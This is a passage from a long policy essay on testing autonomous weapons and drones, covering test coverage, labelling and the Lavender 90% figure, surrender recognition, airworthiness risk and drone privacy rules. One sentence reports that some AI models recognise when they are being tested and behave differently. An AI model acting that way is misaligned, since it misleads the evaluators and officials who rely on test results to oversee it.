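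Testers can find many failures without trying every combination of settings. If the drone fails only when two particular conditions coincide, such as a low sun and wet ground, fewer than twenty well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings for all twenty factors. Those tests would probably miss a failure that requires six conditions at once. Engineers who test a wing at a few speeds can use physics to predict how it will behave at the speeds between, but the guidebook warns that machine-learning components may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts their outputs.

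Testers cannot calculate what percentage of possible situations they have covered without knowing the total. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand possible positions, so a tester can try a program on all of them. Nobody can write a complete list of what a drone may encounter over a town, because the list will include only what somebody thought of. If testers tried every combination of twenty listed factors but forgot that fire engines raise their ladders, they would cover 100% of the list, and the drone might still attack a crew fighting a fire.

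Another measure, code coverage, is the proportion of a program's source code that the tests have run. It helps find untested branches in ordinary software, but the guidebook cautions that it may not show whether testing of the whole autonomous system is complete. It shows very little for a neural network, because classifying a single photograph may run nearly all of the code.

Coverage is even harder to achieve against an enemy. The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of future use, but an enemy can choose the conditions the system faces. Suppose a certain pattern of paint makes the drone mistake a bus for a launcher, and the pattern occurs by chance on one vehicle in a million. Random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who discovers it could paint it on every bus in a city.

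### Whether a test resembles use

Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, describes a dispute over whether test flights showed how accurate missiles would be in war. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California towards an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war with the Soviet Union they would have flown over the Arctic. Critics argued that differences along the route, including in the Earth's gravity, might throw the missiles off course. Defenders replied that engineers understood these effects well enough to correct for them. Neither side could settle the dispute with a test flight along the wartime route.

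MacKenzie showed that the missiles' published accuracy depended on an inference from test flights to wartime flights, and that people had to agree to accept that inference. He did not conclude that the missiles were inaccurate. He also found that the engineers who produced the figures were often less certain of them than the officials who relied on them. A minister who receives a single number for an autonomous weapon is in a similar position to those officials.

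*When the Chick Hits the Fan* (Downer, 2007) describes the same difficulty in a more ordinary test, in which engineers fire dead birds into running jet engines to see whether the engines can survive a bird strike. The engineers have to choose the number, weight and speed of the birds, and people have disagreed about whether the results match what happens when an aircraft meets a flock. No test resembles use in every respect, so engineers must judge which differences matter, and the test itself cannot tell them. The M85's testers had in effect judged that hard ground was similar enough to a Lebanese field for their results to apply there.

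The Pentagon has tried to make tests of AI more realistic. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023) that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and recommended putting a senior leader in charge of the tests. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) set the main rules across the Department of Defense for operational tests, which are meant to show how a system performs in realistic use. The department also issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion to its autonomy guidebook.

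The manual's best safeguard is a set of test data that the developers never see. The developers train the system on one set, adjust it with a second and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set hidden so that nobody can tune the system to pass the final test. This hidden set must represent real operations and include examples unlike those used in training. Testers can also measure how closely their data match the environment where the system will operate.

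To do that, they need to know what the place will be like. The manual suggests using existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning. If the planners never imagined a certain kind of village, it may be missing from the hidden data as well. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, because procedures for testing them are not yet mature.

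Testing also relies on the system behaving in the field as it did on the range. Some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Other systems keep learning after deployment, and for these the autonomy guidebook describes test results as a snapshot. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. This new behaviour would be untested, and might stop the vehicle from crossing a ploughed field.

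### What counts as the right answer

Testers calculate a classifier's accuracy by comparing its output with ground truth, the set of labels they treat as correct. People usually supply these labels by drawing boxes around the objects in an image and choosing a category for each. Whether an object is a rocket launcher is a matter of fact, and someone could settle a doubtful case by inspecting the vehicle. But two officers who agree about everything visible in a photograph of a man may still disagree about whether he is a threat.

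A classifier can get a perfect score by repeating the mistakes of the people who labelled the data. If they labelled every man with a rifle as a fighter, a system that flags every armed herder in a district as a fighter will be marked correct every time. Adding more photographs or a hidden test set would not reveal the error if the same team labelled them.

Lucy Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, develops this into a general objection. Starting from MacKenzie's study of missiles, she separates whether a weapon hits its designated target from whether that target was legitimate, two questions that claims of accuracy tend to conflate. Greater precision cannot reduce doubt about the choice of target, because a missile can land within a metre of a man whom analysts mistook for a bomb-maker.

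Suchman's main case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to automate the labelling of objects in drone video. For the first training set, people labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories. Suchman asks what those categories were, and what would identify the "ISIS pickup truck" mentioned in press coverage. A camera can show that a vehicle is a pickup truck, but calling it an ISIS truck is a claim about the people in it.

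She also cites figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, the bureau counted 190 as children, 534 as civilians, 52 as high-profile targets and the other 2,565 as "other". If everyone in that last group was a militant, militants made up 78% of the dead. If none was, the share was 1.6%. This range shows how little ground truth may exist even years later, and anyone who trained a classifier on such strikes would have to guess the label for three-quarters of the dead. The range does not measure any machine's performance, because people chose these targets without an AI classifier.

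Suchman's evidence doesn't establish her further claim that automating the analysis can only make such operations worse. A written list of categories is easier to criticise than an analyst's hunch if critics can see it, but they usually can't. In a later essay, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, she points out that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish the details needed to judge whether their predictions of threats are valid. Predictive policing is easier to check from outside. The news organisation The Markup found that fewer than 1% of the predictions it checked matched reported crimes.

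Her objection is much weaker for a submarine or a tank, because people rarely dispute what those are. It is strongest for insurgents without uniforms, where the label depends on judging what someone intends or whom he works for.

The testing manual gives officials some ways to raise these questions. It requires "data cards", which can record how people collected and labelled the data, so a tester could find out who decided that a man with a rifle was a fighter. It also makes the Pentagon's five ethical principles part of judging whether a system is effective, so a tester could mark a weapon down for bias. On safety, however, its examples of harm to minimise are harm to "users, equipment, or other systems", and do not include harm to people on the ground.

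### The 90% figure for Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published Yuval Abraham's investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the lists after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. They said officers then often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

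The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack. It also said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the requirements of international law. Outsiders cannot check either account against the records.

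If the officers were right about the check, the sample was large enough, since 300 names with 90% correct gives a margin of error of only about three or four percentage points. The conditions of use are more worrying. One source told Abraham that the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for being a Hamas operative. If the army lowered the bar after the check, the 90% figure no longer applied.

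The labels are more worrying. Another source said the people who trained the system used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the term just as loosely, they could have counted a rescue worker as a correct answer. Even by the army's own estimate, a 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked.

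The officers' figure was a share of the marked names. A developer might instead quote 90% for sensitivity, the share of fighters a classifier flags, and 90% for specificity, the share of everyone else it correctly leaves alone. That is a much weaker claim when fighters are rare. In a town of 10,000 people with 100 fighters, the classifier would flag 90 fighters and 990 other people, so only about 8% of the people it flagged would be fighters.

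| | Fighters | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In this invented town, only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged, or about 8%, are fighters, because the classifier makes the same proportion of mistakes in both groups but there are 99 times as many non-fighters as fighters. This is not an estimate for Lavender, where the reported check was of the flagged names themselves.

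The manual's glossary has a separate term for each of these measures. Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, is 90%. Recall, another word for sensitivity, is also 90%. Precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, is 8%. A program that flagged nobody in the town would have an accuracy of 99%, so a buyer who asked only about accuracy would prefer it. To raise precision to 90% without missing more fighters, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 990 to ten.

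A laboratory test could easily hide this. If the testers used photographs of 500 fighters and 500 other people, the same classifier would get 90% on all three measures. According to the manual, testers should report measures such as these and use data that represent real operations. They need to do both because precision measured on an unrepresentative mix of people is no better than accuracy.

### Weapon and user together

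Nathan Wood, a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, thinks critics expect the wrong thing from reliability figures. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, he argues that a machine's reliability depends on how it is used, where and by whom, so it can't be reduced to a single score. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a marine keeps clearing the sand out. Wood concludes that people should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user.

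He gives the example of missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in their field of view and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a commander fires one into an area that has both, and it destroys the civilian transmitter, the missile has behaved predictably and the commander has been negligent. By this reasoning, the missile that struck a radar on a hospital roof met its specification, and the fault lies in how somebody used it.

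Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, applies the same idea to the law of war, which he reads as regulating the use of weapons more than the weapons themselves. A weapon that finds tanks by their sound or vibration may also attack heavy construction vehicles. Using it could be lawful where there are no such vehicles and unlawful beside a building site. This is a good argument against banning a weapon because it failed in one setting.

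Testing is harder if reliability depends on the user. Results from the manufacturer's engineers may not apply to a tired conscript with two days' training, so testers will need to recruit people like him. The Department of Defense manual moves in this direction by requiring tests of whether users can predict what a system will do and react when it does something unexpected.

The comparison with the rifle is weakest after launch, because a marine can clear sand from a rifle but a commander cannot correct a mistaken classification by a drone that is out of radio contact. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook notes that systems acting without human control shift responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The commander still decides when and where to launch, but to do that well she needs to know where the drone is likely to make mistakes, and gaps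 in test coverage may leave her without that information.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, concede much of this. They write that when nobody can see how a system reaches its outputs, users may not know what mistakes it could make, and so may be unable to set limits that would prevent those mistakes. They propose training people in practical judgment, which they think cannot be reduced to rules or fully quantified. They also observe that a system may correctly identify a lawful target and miss a moral reason not to attack it. Suchman holds a similar view on that point but is much less optimistic about using the weapons. Wood and Rebera add that judgment is a resource that can run out, which is a reason to worry about an officer approving a name every 20 seconds.

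### Recognising surrender

The law forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, assumes that a machine can tell soldiers from civilians and asks whether it could also recognise surrender. A tank crew that wants to surrender typically turns the gun to the rear, opens the hatches and climbs out, and a machine might learn to recognise that. Surrender by infantry is harder to recognise, because their signals vary with the setting and some soldiers pretend to surrender in order to attack.

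Before anyone can test a weapon for this ability, someone has to decide how good it must be. Sparrow describes three possible standards:

- the weapon recognises surrender as well as soldiers actually do in the field;
- it does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check;
- it comes close to never attacking anyone who has surrendered.

The standards differ because soldiers are sometimes careless. Suppose that the average soldier wrongly attacks 10% of those who try to surrender, and a conscientious soldier 2%. By the calculation used for sorties, a weapon would need 29 error-free trials to show that it is no worse than the average soldier, and 149 to show that it is no worse than the conscientious one. No number of trials could demonstrate perfection, which is why Sparrow asks only for near-perfection. If that meant one error in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 error-free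 trials.

Statistics can supply these numbers but cannot determine which standard to use. Sparrow does not choose one. He thinks people who judge weapons by their consequences should accept the first, since a machine that matches soldiers would do no more harm than they do, although soldiers' conduct is difficult to measure. Those who believe we owe something to each person who surrenders should insist on at least the second, because sending a machine does not reduce what we owe. The case for the third is that human eyesight and attention have limits that a machine might not have.

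Testers would also have trouble establishing the ground truth about surrender. On a range, actors play the soldiers, so every surrender is feigned. One actor is assigned to surrender sincerely and another to hide a grenade, and the weapon has to tell them apart even though the difference exists mainly in the script.

Wood replies that the law requires less than this. It protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so an attacker has to recognise the expression but need not know what the soldier intends. A machine can learn to recognise someone laying down a weapon and raising both hands, and he cites reports that some South Korean sentry guns already recognise several such signs. This makes recognition of surrender much easier to test, because actors can perform the gestures without meaning them. Wood's answer also has the advantage of being based on an existing legal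 rule rather than the manufacturer's convenience.

It helps a man less if he is too badly wounded to raise his hands. The law also protects him if an attacker should recognise his condition, but Wood argues that what an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available. An infantryman in a trench must notice things that a pilot overhead cannot. If the same reasoning covers machines, an army could face a lower standard by buying a drone with worse cameras. Wood would answer that a weapon's limits restrict where its users may send it, and don't excuse them. A commander could follow that rule only if somebody had measured the limits.

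Sparrow considers several ways to avoid the problem of recognising surrender, including electronic beacons that soldiers could switch on to give themselves up. Regular armies might fit them to tanks and ships, but militias probably would not have them, and a soldier whose beacon had broken could be killed while surrendering. Sparrow sees more promise in restricting autonomous weapons to domains such as naval warfare, where signs of surrender are easier to recognise. This would leave fewer situations to test, but armies would have to give up many of the uses they want.

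### Fewer testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone independent of the armed services would assess whether new weapons worked in realistic conditions. The office oversees the services' tests of major weapons and reports to Congress and the secretary of defense. It issued the manual on testing AI in December 2024.

In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services kept their own test agencies, which plan and carry out most of the tests, so testing continued. Slow testing can also harm soldiers, who may have to fight without a weapon that would have protected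 them. But the department lost much of its capacity to have test plans and results examined by someone outside the service that wanted the weapon.

The department's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports, but the Senate committee's draft defence bill would give the office the new duty of ensuring that autonomous weapons function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". That wording addresses two of the hardest problems in test coverage, an open environment and an enemy who looks for gaps. To carry out this duty, the office would need people to build decoys, question the labels and compare the test range with the places where the weapon will be used.

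Without those people, the wording still has some value, since a member of Congress could ask whether the tests took place and object if they hadn't. But an office with too few staff will depend more on what contractors and the services choose to send it. It could correctly calculate the upper bound of 1 in 100 from the contractor's report of 300 clean sorties without learning that the range had no fire engines.

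## What airworthiness covers for drones

Airworthiness is an aircraft's ability to fly safely within approved limits, such as a maximum weight. Armed forces approve an aircraft as airworthy separately from judging how well it picks targets. A drone that mistakes fire engines for rocket launchers can be airworthy, because the mistake doesn't affect how safely it flies.

### How an aircraft gets approved

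The main American military reference is the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516C), which covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It is guidance, so engineers select the criteria that suit each design. Under the U.S. Air Force's *AWB-100A*, a bulletin on the approval process, that selection becomes the aircraft's "certification basis". Approval then follows from a compliance report, in which the engineers cite the evidence for each criterion and describe the risks from any that the aircraft does not meet.

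An aircraft that fails to meet a criterion may still be allowed to fly. In an example from the U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017), a team modifies an aircraft without showing that the new wiring stays clear of the hydraulic lines, and contact between them could start a fire. The team grades that risk with a version of the matrix in MIL-STD-882E, and an official must accept the risk before the aircraft gets its flight authorisation. Some criteria contain words such as "acceptable", which the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-516B*, an earlier edition of the handbook, left each implementing office to define. Airworthiness is therefore partly a decision about risk, and officials can get it wrong, as they did with a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006.

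### When nobody is aboard

The people most likely to die when an airliner crashes are on board, and engineers who protect them also protect anyone underneath, wherever the aircraft flies. A drone has no crew to protect, but people on the ground and in other aircraft still need protection. Oxygen masks and escape hatches no longer matter, while the radio link to the operator becomes vital. *Tailoring an Airworthiness Document to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a Virginia Tech thesis, proposes a three-stage method for working out which criteria in an airworthiness handbook are still relevant.

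NATO's STANAG 4671 adapts European civil rules for light aircraft to fixed-wing military drones weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms. It classes an uncontrolled crash that could kill someone as catastrophic, and the loss of the drone in a forced landing where nobody is likely to die as less serious. A companion standard for lighter drones allows more frequent failures in the smallest ones, which do less damage when they fall.

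The same fault can also receive a lower risk grade when an aircraft has no crew. The Air Force's risk bulletin encourages programmes to calculate risk per sortie for crewed aircraft, partly for the crew's safety, but lets drones that stay up for many hours use risk per flight hour. Suppose a fault causes a fatal crash four times in a million flight hours. The hourly risk is graded Serious, but over a 20-hour sortie the probability is about 80 in a million and the grade rises to High, so a more senior official must accept the risk. The hourly figure suits people on the ground better, since their exposure depends on how long the drone is overhead, but they also need to know how many hours it will fly.

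The bulletin accounts for flying time by requiring an estimate of expected future losses. A fault that destroys an aircraft once in 100,000 hours has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying one during a 100-hour test programme. In a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year, the same fault would destroy an average of one aircraft a year.

### One drone over a town and a desert

Engineers can estimate the danger to people on the ground by multiplying four numbers:

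Expected deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × area struck × people per unit area × chance that a person in that area dies

Suppose a large drone crashes four times in 100,000 flight hours. The wreckage from each crash strikes 500 square metres and kills half the people in that area, since buildings shelter the rest.

| | Town | Near-empty desert |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per flight hour | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
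| Area struck | 0.0005 km² | 0.0005 km² |
| People per km² | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| Chance of death | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected deaths per million flight hours | 20 | 0.001 |

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation regulators developed for civil drones, uses the same reasoning. An operator starts with a ground risk score based on the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below. In the latest version, each tenfold increase in population density generally adds one point. The operator can lower the score, for example by fitting a parachute. The operator then assesses the risk of hitting other aircraft. Higher risks require stronger evidence that the drone and its operator are safe.

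The calculations behind SORA are based on a target of no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The drone in the example would be expected to cause twenty times that many deaths over the town and a thousandth as many over the desert. Its operator could meet the target by making the drone twenty times more reliable, or by flying it only where there are fewer than 100 people per square kilometre. The second option is usually much cheaper and makes the drone acceptable without changing it.

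Flying over fewer people saves lives, but it doesn't make any individual below safer. If the drone circles over one square kilometre and its wreckage is equally likely to land anywhere in that area, the chance that a crash kills a given resident is one in 100 million per hour in both the town and the desert. A townsperson with the drone overhead for an hour a day has about a 1 in 274,000 chance of dying this way in a year. For a herder with the drone overhead all day and night, the chance is about 1 in 11,000. The desert flights score better because there are so few herders. Under Hansson's ethical risk analysis, it would also matter whether the herder gains anything from the flights or had a say in them.

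Average population density can also mislead, because surveillance drones go where people are. A drone that watches a weekly market may spend most of its time above 200 people, even if the district's average density is close to zero.

### Crash rates in public argument

Much of the public argument about drone crashes has been about the Predator and the larger Reaper, armed American drones that crews fly remotely. In the five years to fiscal 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 for the U-2, a crewed spy plane. Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported about 6.6 accidents per 100,000 hours for the Predator. One calculation puts the lifetime rates, which include the early years, at 7.58 for the Predator and 4.58 for the Reaper.

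An officer named Montgomery told the magazine and other reporters that it was "unfair" to think of the Predator's mishap rate as high. He said people noticed many crashes because Predators were flying about ten times as many hours as a typical F-16 wing in combat. The extra hours explain the number of crashes but not the rate, which already accounts for hours flown. His better argument was that the Predator's safety was improving faster than the F-16's had when the F-16 entered service in large numbers.

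In the U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*, an officer named Marshall said he would rather have military drones over his house than general aviation, which is mostly private flying in light aircraft. The article gave a rate of 3.23 losses per 100,000 hours for the drones and more than 12 for general aviation. This comparison favors the drones because American civil accident figures include light aircraft with substantial but repairable damage. A Reaper also weighs about four times as much as a common four-seat Cessna and would do more damage if it hit the house.

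Comparisons over time are difficult too. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* reports 13 drone mishaps in the most serious class in fiscal 2011, or 3.83 per 100,000 hours. With so few mishaps, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere between about 2 and 6.5. The Air Force had also recently raised the damage threshold for that class from $1 million to $2 million, which removed some mishaps from the count but did not make them less likely.

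Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* found that mishap rates for the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk surveillance drone had fallen, although the total number of drone mishaps had not. This can happen if drones fly more. A fleet that halves its crash rate but doubles its flying hours will have as many crashes as before, and the number of crashes is what matters to people living under its routes.

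Critics of drone strikes who cite crashes will lose that argument if the crash rate falls, even though their main objection is to the killing.

### What the certificate leaves out

Airworthiness engineers examine weapons and cameras only as things attached to an aircraft. They check that a missile leaves the wing without hitting the tail and that a camera does not interfere with the flight controls. Their work does not include what the missile hits or whom the camera films. STANAG 4671 does not cover the release of weapons, and SORA expressly excludes privacy and hazardous payloads such as weapons.

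For an armed drone, these omissions can be far larger than the calculated ground risk. If the drone over the desert fired one missile every 1,000 hours and killed three people each time, it would kill 3,000 people per million flight hours, compared with 0.001 from crashes. The risk bulletin uses MIL-STD-882E's definition of a mishap, so it would not count those deaths if they were intentional.

Other safety guidance covers some effects of weapons. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) makes a serious attempt to address one way that autonomy can kill the wrong person. It warns that a system without direct human control could attack a target that is no longer hostile, where a person might have noticed the change and held fire.

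A drone can also affect people below without crashing or firing. In 2012, law clinics at Stanford and New York University published *Living Under Drones*, which drew on interviews with people from north-west Pakistan. Some said they avoided funerals and other gatherings, or kept children home from school, because they could hear drones and did not know when one would strike. A charity opposed to the strikes proposed the study, and a legal group that represented victims helped find interviewees, so the sample was not random. But if their accounts are even roughly right, greater reliability could make this harm worse, since a drone that rarely breaks down can stay overhead longer.

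### A privacy group sues the regulator

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had to state whether its responsibility for safety covers surveillance. Its rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, did not require an airworthiness certificate (FAA, 2016). The drones had to stay within their pilots' sight and could not fly over bystanders without a waiver, so they were unlikely to fall on anyone.

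The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, wanted the rules to protect privacy also. It had already lost one case in May 2016 because it filed too late, according to Hunton's *Privacy provisions not included in small drone rule*. The FAA replied that Congress had not told it to consider privacy, and that it had never tried to protect privacy by regulating cameras that did not affect an aircraft's airworthiness or safe flight. EPIC sued again, arguing among other things that the agency had interpreted "hazard" too narrowly.

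The court never ruled on that argument. Judge Sentelle (2018), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Aviation Administration*, wrote that EPIC lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because it had not shown a concrete injury. Two members of its advisory board had said they feared constant monitoring. For the rules to harm them, more drones would have to fly nearby, carry cameras, record footage and invade the two members' privacy. Sentelle considered this chain of events too speculative. Even if the court accepted an argument from risk, EPIC would have needed to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm.

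EPIC objected that the agency had considered only physical dangers, but it lost, partly because it could not show that its own members faced a high enough risk. The court applies similar requirements to many other kinds of case, but they are especially hard to meet in a case about drones and privacy, because a resident usually cannot tell what a passing drone is recording.

The FAA's remit was also less fixed than its reply implied. Its *Unmanned Aircraft System Test Site Program* (2013) had set privacy requirements for drone test sites. The agency had individual agreements with those sites, which gave it more freedom to set conditions than it may have had over drone operators nationwide.

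The agency does publish privacy assessments of its drone rules. One assessment (FAA, 2016) examined the information the agency would hold about pilots and treated surveillance by drones as outside the rule's scope. The agency carried out another for its 2025 proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS) Operations*, because that rule would also require people to submit information. Residents who hear that the FAA has assessed a drone rule's effects on privacy could easily assume that it considered their own privacy, and in that case the assessment would hide their question.

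### Flights beyond visual line of sight

Under Part 107, most commercial pilots need a waiver to fly a drone out of sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this is a significant limitation after disasters, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, to make such flights routine.

Drones under Part 108 could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) and fly no higher than 400 feet. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, they would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. Manufacturers would instead test them against industry standards. Part 108 would set five categories of population density, with stricter requirements as density rises, and would prohibit flights over large outdoor crowds. Autonomy Global (2025) reports that the FAA would take its density figures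 from LandScan USA, a population dataset from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

When the FAA (2022) set airworthiness criteria for the Wingcopter 198, a delivery drone, it based durability and reliability tests on the drone's operating limits after dropping a plan to base them on population density.

The most contested part of the Part 108 proposal is its right-of-way rule, under which crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones. DroneXL (2026) blames this dispute for the FAA missing President Trump's deadline of 1 February 2026. The agency reopened public comments on the issue in January. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review in July and was still there on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress.

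Who must give way is partly a question of values, because the answer determines whether pilots or drone companies are responsible for avoiding collisions. The FAA's process absorbed that question. Pilots could object and the agency asked for more comments, because collisions are clearly within its remit, but people who objected to cameras over their gardens had no comparable opportunity.

### Whether other laws cover the rest

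A narrow certificate has advantages. Engineers who understand how wings fail have no special knowledge of privacy or the law of war, and the FAA was open about not judging surveillance. The News Media Coalition (2022) defended the same division of work when an advisory committee considered longer drone flights. It cited a committee task group's view that the process was "not suited for drafting comprehensive privacy laws". News organisations have their own reasons to want few limits on cameras, but the public also benefits when they can film a flood or a protest.

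This division works only if somebody else protects privacy. *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union and Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), submitted to the FAA, said that nobody did and described the case law on aerial surveillance as murky. About 20 states had consumer privacy laws, but these relied on notifying people and getting their consent, which is hard to do for everyone below a flight path.

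The groups overstated the gap. Florida, for instance, prohibits using a drone to watch people without their written consent on private property where they can reasonably expect privacy. But to use that law, a resident must first find out who flew the drone and what it recorded. ACLU and EPIC therefore asked the FAA to make operators publish the purpose of their flights, the sensors on board and what happens to the data. They also wanted operators to collect only the data a flight needs, so that a drone inspecting a railway might black out neighbouring gardens. An aviation agency could require the disclosures without deciding how much surveillance is acceptable.

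ACLU and EPIC also wanted towns to be able to restrict or ban drone flights. They answer the usual objection, that aviation needs uniform national rules, by saying that most drones, unlike airliners, stay fairly local. This argument is weaker for the longer flights that Part 108 would allow. The FAA has a separate environmental review process, described in its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, but such a review doesn't give a town the power to refuse a flight.

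The gaps are wider for military drones abroad. The law of war limits whom a Reaper may attack, and MIL-STD-882E now mentions civilian deaths and injuries, but neither does much to protect a village that a drone circles for months without firing. The American constitution's limits on searches generally do not protect foreigners in their own countries. The villagers' government could refuse to let the drone use its airspace, if it controls that airspace and takes the villagers' views into account.

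## Comparing machines with human drivers and soldiers

Engineers who know a machine's failure rate still need a standard for judging it. For driving and fighting, an obvious standard is how well people do those jobs now. Using this standard replaces the question of whether a machine should be allowed to do the job with the question of whether it does the job better than a person.

For some tasks, whether a machine kills fewer people than a human would is close to the right question. Few people think it is wrong in itself for a machine to steer a car, so a lower death rate than human drivers have is most of the case for letting it drive. Critics of autonomous weapons deny that the same reasoning applies to shooting people.

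### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, set out the best-known version of the argument as it applies to weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He expected robots to obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to unnecessarily hitting a non-combatant or damaging Iraqi property.

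Arkin argued that a robot can hold fire while uncertainty remains because it need not protect itself. It does not act out of fear or revenge. It can also avoid the human habit of forcing new information to fit expectations, which may have contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He designed a software component, the "ethical governor", to block any shot the robot proposes unless its orders require an attack and no rule, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, forbids it. Arkin later supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet this standard.

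The survey is evidence that soldiers behave badly, but not that robots would behave better. Nobody has measured how often either kills unlawfully per engagement. Arkin's comparison also favours robots because it sets them against frightened infantry. The crew of a remotely flown drone is in no danger, so an army could gain much of the benefit of removing fear while leaving the decision to fire to a person.

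The value of consistency also depends on the orders. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, place autonomous weapons under misuse, where a system may work exactly as designed and the danger comes from what people intend. Some soldiers would refuse an order to kill every man with a rifle in a district of armed herders, but Arkin's governor would refuse only if somebody had written a rule against it. Arkin could reply that many soldiers would obey, and that an army wanting to respect the law could install the right rule in every robot at once.

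### The dignity objection

Other critics think Arkin's comparison doesn't address the main moral objection. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have power over life and death. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a decision to kill requires human deliberation. On this view, a person whom a machine selects and kills is wronged even if the machine made no mistake, because nobody considered whether to spare him.

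Suppose a soldier and a robot each lawfully shoot an enemy conscript from the same distance. The objection implies that the robot's victim has a complaint that the soldier's victim does not. Lowering the robot's error rate would not address that complaint, because neither shooting was an error.

The objection that autonomous weapons violate dignity because they do not consider the individuals they kill also applies to a gun crew firing artillery at map coordinates. There seems to be little dignity, either, in being killed by someone who hates you. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey concluded that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too, so opponents should not rely on dignity alone. Defenders of the objection can answer that somebody chose the coordinates and could have chosen otherwise. But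 somebody also decides to launch the robot and chooses which class of people it will attack, so the difference may be one of degree.

### Standards for self-driving cars

ISO 26262, one of the three safety standards car makers mainly rely on, was first published in 2011 and deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The last grade is called controllability, and Koopman (2024) points out that it goes beyond the classical combination of probability and severity. If the brakes weaken gradually, a driver can slow down early, but a robotaxi has no driver to do that.

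ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a cyclist because the sun is low. UL 4600, written for vehicles without a human driver, calls for a safety case from the developer, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the work on UL 4600. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object that the industry's safety terms still concentrate on identified hazards and assume that a human supervises the car.

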